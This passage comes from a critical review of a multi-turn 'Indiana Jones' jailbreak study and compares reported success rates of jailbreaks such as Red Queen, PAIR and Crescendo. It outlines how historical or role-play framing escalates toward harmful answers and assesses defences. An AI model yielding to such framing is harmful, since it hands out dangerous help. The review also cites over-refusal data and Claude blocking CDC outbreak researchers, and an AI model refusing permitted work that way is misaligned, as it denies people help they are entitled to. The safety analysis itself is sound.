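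The other two modes are more like role-play. Arguing a harmful position for the sake of debate is close to playing a part, and reworking a novel can mean writing fiction. Ding and colleagues give no success rates by mode, so their results don't show whether real history works better than the other two.

Red Queen, another attack they used for comparison, relies on a false story about the user. *AVISE* (2026) describes the attack as presenting a scenario and asking for help preventing a harmful act, in the hope that the model will explain how someone would commit it. The original paper, *RED QUEEN* (2024), spreads the story over three to five rounds. The researchers combined 40 scenarios with 14 categories of harm to generate about 56,000 conversations.

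### Testing the authors' comparison

Ding and colleagues report that their attack beat all the earlier methods they tried. Ren and colleagues also tested several attacks on GPT-4o, and the two sets of results overlap only for PAIR:

| Attack on GPT-4o | Ding and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana Jones | 98.9% | not tested |
| ActorAttack | not tested | 84.5% |
| Crescendo | not tested | 62.0% |
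| Red Queen | 61.6% | not tested |
| DeepInception | 26.1% | not tested |
| PAIR | 8.6% | 39.0% |

The PAIR result is the most doubtful. Ding and colleagues wrongly describe PAIR as a method with fixed templates that "relies heavily on manual engineering" and cannot adapt. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes it as fully automating the search for jailbreaks, without a human in the loop. If the team ran PAIR as a fixed set of prompts, they did not measure PAIR itself. Russinovich and colleagues also measured much higher rates for PAIR against the earlier GPT-4. It succeeded in 40.0% of attempts on average, and at least once in ten attempts for 76% of requests. For Claude 3.5, however, Ren and colleagues measured a similarly low rate of 3.0%, compared with the 5.5% that Ding and colleagues report.

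The overall rates are hard to compare because they average different requests and different sets of scenarios. Ding and colleagues sorted each earlier method's own content into their twelve scenarios instead of running every attack on the same keywords. As a result, DeepInception has no figure for political lobbying, and Red Queen has none for financial advice or legal opinion.

The fourth method in the comparison, MM-SafetyBench, is a set of test prompts designed mainly for models that process images. Its financial-advice prompts succeeded 99.5% of the time against Llama 3.2, compared with 5.4% for PAIR's. Since models often give financial advice without any attack, PAIR's low rate suggests that its requests were much harder or that the judges assessed its answers more strictly.

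Red Queen's success rates against GPT-4o are surprisingly uniform, ranging from 60.8% to 64.6% across ten scenarios as different as pornography and fraud. With only a few dozen conversations per scenario, chance alone would probably have spread the rates more widely. The sample may have been much larger, since Red Queen includes thousands of conversations for each category of harm, but Ding and colleagues do not state how many they ran or explain why the subject made so little difference.

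The paper also contains plain errors. In the first version, the text gives Red Queen's rate for GPT-4o as 64.8%, which is the table's figure for Claude 3.5. It gives PAIR's rates for GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 as 18.6% and 16.5%, each ten points above the table, and MM-SafetyBench's highest rate as 77.3%, where the table has 85.7%. The revision drops these sentences. In both versions, the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 figures for Red Queen, PAIR and MM-SafetyBench are swapped between the summary table and the appendix, a difference of under three points each time. A larger mistake is in the appendix, which gives MM-SafetyBench averages of 85.7% for Qwen 2.5 and 82.8% for Gemma 2, although the twelve scenario rates listed above them average 71.5% and 69.8%.

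None of these errors puts an earlier method ahead of the Indiana Jones attack, and several make the earlier methods look better than they should. The omission of Crescendo and ActorAttack matters more. Both were public before January 2025, escalate over several rounds, and had high published success rates against GPT-4 or GPT-4o. A comparison that included them, with the same requests, the same number of attempts and judges who did not know which attack produced each answer, could show whether the Indiana Jones attack is any stronger than the attacks most similar to it.

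## Defences: what was tested, what was proposed and what has worked since

Ding and colleagues tested their attack against two defences, both of which add text to the target's input and leave the model itself unchanged. Each defence lowered the success rate on every target, but never below 55%:

| Target | No defence | Self-reminder | In-context defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 63.4% | 71.2% |
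| Claude 3.5 | 100% | 86.6% | 66.6% |
| Llama 3.2 | 94.1% | 58.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 100% | 93.0% | 89.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 100% | 82.2% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 (revision only) | 100% | 62.3% | 65.2% |

The doubts about how the judges scored success apply here too. But a lenient standard would raise the success rates both with and without a defence, so it matters less when comparing them.

### Two additions to the prompt

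A self-reminder is a pair of short instructions, one before the user's message and one after it, telling the model to answer responsibly. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* on 580 single messages, each combining one of 58 jailbreak prompts with one of ten harmful instructions. The ASR fell from 67.21% to 19.34% for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and from 20.00% to 4.65% for GPT-4. It fell only from 86.69% to 69.62% for Vicuna, which had weak safeguards, so self-reminders apparently depend on earlier safety training.

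Of the 58 prompts, 57 told the model to adopt a persona that did not have to follow the usual rules, and a reminder directly contradicts that instruction. The reminders did less against the Indiana Jones attack, possibly because its questions about Dillinger contain no such instruction and a model can discuss a dead bank robber responsibly.

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) introduced the term "in-context defence" for a method that places several harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's query to encourage the model to continue the pattern. The sample refusals can be collected by asking the model the harmful questions directly, so they demonstrate refusals it would already give and offer little guidance on when a conversation about history has gone too far.

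But for this defence Ding and colleagues cite a different paper, *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024), which sets language models against each other for ten iterations. An attacking model improves failed jailbreaks by drawing on successful ones, while the defending side analyses why jailbreaks succeeded and puts the lessons into a system prompt. Zhou and colleagues compare their method with the older in-context defence, so it is unclear which of the two Ding and colleagues used. Zhou and colleagues also tested their method on jailbreak prompts attached to a harmful request, and neither method was designed for a conversation that starts harmlessly.

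Both defences worked better against the other attacks in the paper than against Indiana Jones. For example, self-reminders cut Red Queen's success rate on Claude 3.5 from 64.8% to 21.0%. On GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, Indiana Jones still had a higher success rate against either defence than any other method had with no defence. The flaws in that comparison make the exact margins doubtful, but one would expect this pattern if the defences mainly counteract visible tricks.

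Ding and colleagues report only overall rates for the defended models, so it is unclear whether the defences blocked instructions for fraud more or less often than advice on lobbying. In the paper's first version, they also do not specify whether the target saw the reminder in every round or only in the first. This could matter because a reminder given only in the first round would be more than 2,000 tokens back by round 5.

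### What the authors proposed

The first version of the paper promises a "defensive framework" but never sets one out. The revision suggests that developers label harmful knowledge during pretraining, so that a model learns which material it may hold for purposes such as history but should never use to fulfil a request. It also suggests filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and calls for refusals that take account of the whole dialogue.

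In an interview with Tech Xplore, the researchers recommended better filters and named unlearning as a subject for future work, according to a summary by the security news site iHLS, *Researchers Discover New Way to Bypass Safety Filters in Large Language Models*. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or can no longer use, particular knowledge.

Ding and colleagues tested none of these proposals. Other researchers have tested several of them, or close variants, but not against this attack.

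### Training models to refuse questions about the past

The most direct remedy is to extend refusal training to historical questions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried this after finding that the past tense alone could jailbreak many models. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on 50 other requests. To keep the model from refusing everything, they mixed in ordinary conversations. The number of refusals stayed the same in each mixture, and only the number of ordinary conversations changed:

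| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The training works against the attack it targets. The 2% mixture also refused fewer harmless requests than Llama 3 8B, which refused 19% of them and had a similar attack success rate of 27%.

The rarer attackers are, the more honest users are turned away for each attacker stopped by the last step to 0%. Suppose that 10,000 people ask borderline questions, that ten of them mean harm, and that the rates in the table apply. The 2% mixture would stop five attackers who would otherwise have succeeded and turn away about 300 more honest users than before, or about 60 for each attacker stopped. Moving to the 5% mixture would stop two or three more attackers and turn away another 1,600 honest users, or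 more than 600 for each additional attacker stopped.

These over-refusal rates come from 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, not from questions about history. A model trained to refuse harmful past-tense questions might well refuse genuine historical ones more often than the table suggests. This training also might not stop the Indiana Jones attack, which moves to the present day by round 3. The model learned to refuse single questions, and the experiment did not test whether it would still refuse after several rounds of harmless discussion.

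### Keeping the knowledge out, or taking it out

If models have too much knowledge, as Li argued, developers could remove the dangerous material from the data before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered out text relevant to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the remaining data. The filtered models performed as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning the missing knowledge during further training of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text about biological threats.

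This is strong evidence that filtering training data can work for a narrow technical subject. It should also work well against the Indiana Jones attack, which relies on the target model for the facts. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that was given to them, so a chatbot with a search tool might find what its training left out.

Most of the paper's twelve scenarios would be much harder to filter. Knowledge of how people commit fraud or rob banks is spread across newspapers, court reports, biographies and crime novels. A filter strict enough to remove it would also remove a good deal of ordinary history, making the model worse at answering the questions historians ask.

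Labelling, as the revision proposes, would avoid this loss because the model would keep the material. But the same facts about Herman Lamm's planning and rehearsals can answer a student's question or a robber's, so even with a label, the model would have to decide from the conversation which of them is asking.

Unlearning would let developers avoid retraining a model from scratch, but the evidence so far is discouraging. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2025) examined models edited with RMU, one of the leading unlearning methods. Further training on just ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities. So did removing particular directions from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Since the ten examples had nothing to do with the hazardous subjects, most of the knowledge was probably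 still in the model.

These two results matter most for models that anyone can download, because users of a closed chatbot cannot retrain it or edit its activations. But Łucki et al. also found that existing jailbreak methods, which earlier work had reported as ineffective against unlearning, could succeed when applied carefully. They question whether unlearning has any advantage over ordinary safety training.

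### Filters that read questions and answers

OpenAI put an input filter in front of its o1 models, a separate system that can block a message regardless of how the main model would respond. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion sent their harmful requests, the filter blocked 78% of the direct ones but only 27% of the past-tense versions. A filter that stops about a quarter of attempts only delays an attacker who can rephrase and try again. Within 20 attempts, the past-tense attack got past both the filter and the refusal training on 78% of requests to o1-preview, although the answers tended to be less specific than those of other models.

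Input filters are less effective against this attack because its early questions are harmless. Output filters can catch it more easily, since a workable plan for a crime looks much the same whatever conversation led to it. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which check both inputs and outputs, are models trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, in which the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

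*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later version that judges each answer together with the conversation before it. The earlier system examined outputs in isolation, which left it open to attacks that spread or disguise the harmful content. In the later version, one classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second, which needs more computation. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth of the computation needed to run a full classifier on every exchange.

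This is the closest thing to the dialogue-aware safeguard that Ding and colleagues called for. But more context doesn't always help. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a harmful answer looked less harmful in a model's internal activations when the model's context included the Crescendo conversation that led to it. The newer Anthropic system relies partly on probes of such activations. It may avoid the same problem because it is trained on whole exchanges and uses other classifiers alongside the probes, but it would need to be tested on conversations about history that build slowly.

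Anthropic built the classifiers mainly to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their success is little evidence of how well a filter would handle fraud or hate speech. In those areas, the line between information and assistance is less clear, and many more people have innocent reasons to ask.

### Who else asks these questions

A teacher preparing a lesson on the Great Depression might ask for a list of famous bank robbers. A historian might ask why one of them was more successful than the rest. A novelist with a modern setting might ask how well the old methods would work today, which is the third round of the attack. The attacker asks the same questions, so a defence that looks only at the opening of the conversation cannot stop the attacker without also stopping these people.

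It makes more sense for a model to judge its answer than to guess the user's purpose. The published reply about Dillinger would be useful to the novelist, and there is little reason to block it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues showed in an experiment with o3 how much refusals can depend on wording. They advocate training that rewards a model for being as helpful as it can within limits on what the answer may contain. The model still has to recognise when detail becomes dangerous, and a patient attacker could try to collect harmful information piece by piece over several answers.

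### Multi-turn tests of models in 2026

The technology company Cisco has tested newer models than Ding and colleagues did, running other multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, published the results in May. The ASR ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). The technology site Enterprise DNA gives figures for some of the models:

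| Model | Single message | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 2.19–3.64% | 11.16–16.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |

The highest multi-turn rate, 88.30%, was for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. The weakness is much more severe in some companies' models than in others, which suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce it. The figures do not show how much of the resistance comes from training and how much from filters.

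Conley and Chang argue that single-message tests are not enough to base safety decisions on, partly because multi-turn tests rank the models differently. For example, a Claude model had the lowest single-message rate, but a non-Claude model had the lowest multi-turn rate, 7.9%. eSecurity Planet's *Multi-Turn Attacks Expose Ongoing Weaknesses Across Frontier AI Models* reports that in Cisco's earlier study of open models, multi-turn rates were two to ten times as high as single-message rates.

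Extra attempts may explain part of this increase. If each message to GPT-5.4 had an independent 2.74% chance of success, at least one of ten messages would succeed about 24% of the time ($1 - 0.9726^{10} \approx 0.243$), almost exactly the multi-turn rate. But a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again, so ten separate attempts would probably succeed less than 24% of the time. The conversation itself therefore seems to help, though the comparison does not show by how much.

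*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that Cisco researchers obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five rounds. The headline adds that success rates "hit 88%". This matches the top rate in Cisco's May report, which was for Grok, not one of those three models. The figure probably comes from that broader test and is not the share of bioweapon questions that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini answered.

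Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during an outbreak of hantavirus, a disease people catch mainly from rodents. Claude models were among the most resistant in Cisco's tests, yet in the same year they gave attackers some of what they wanted and blocked these researchers.
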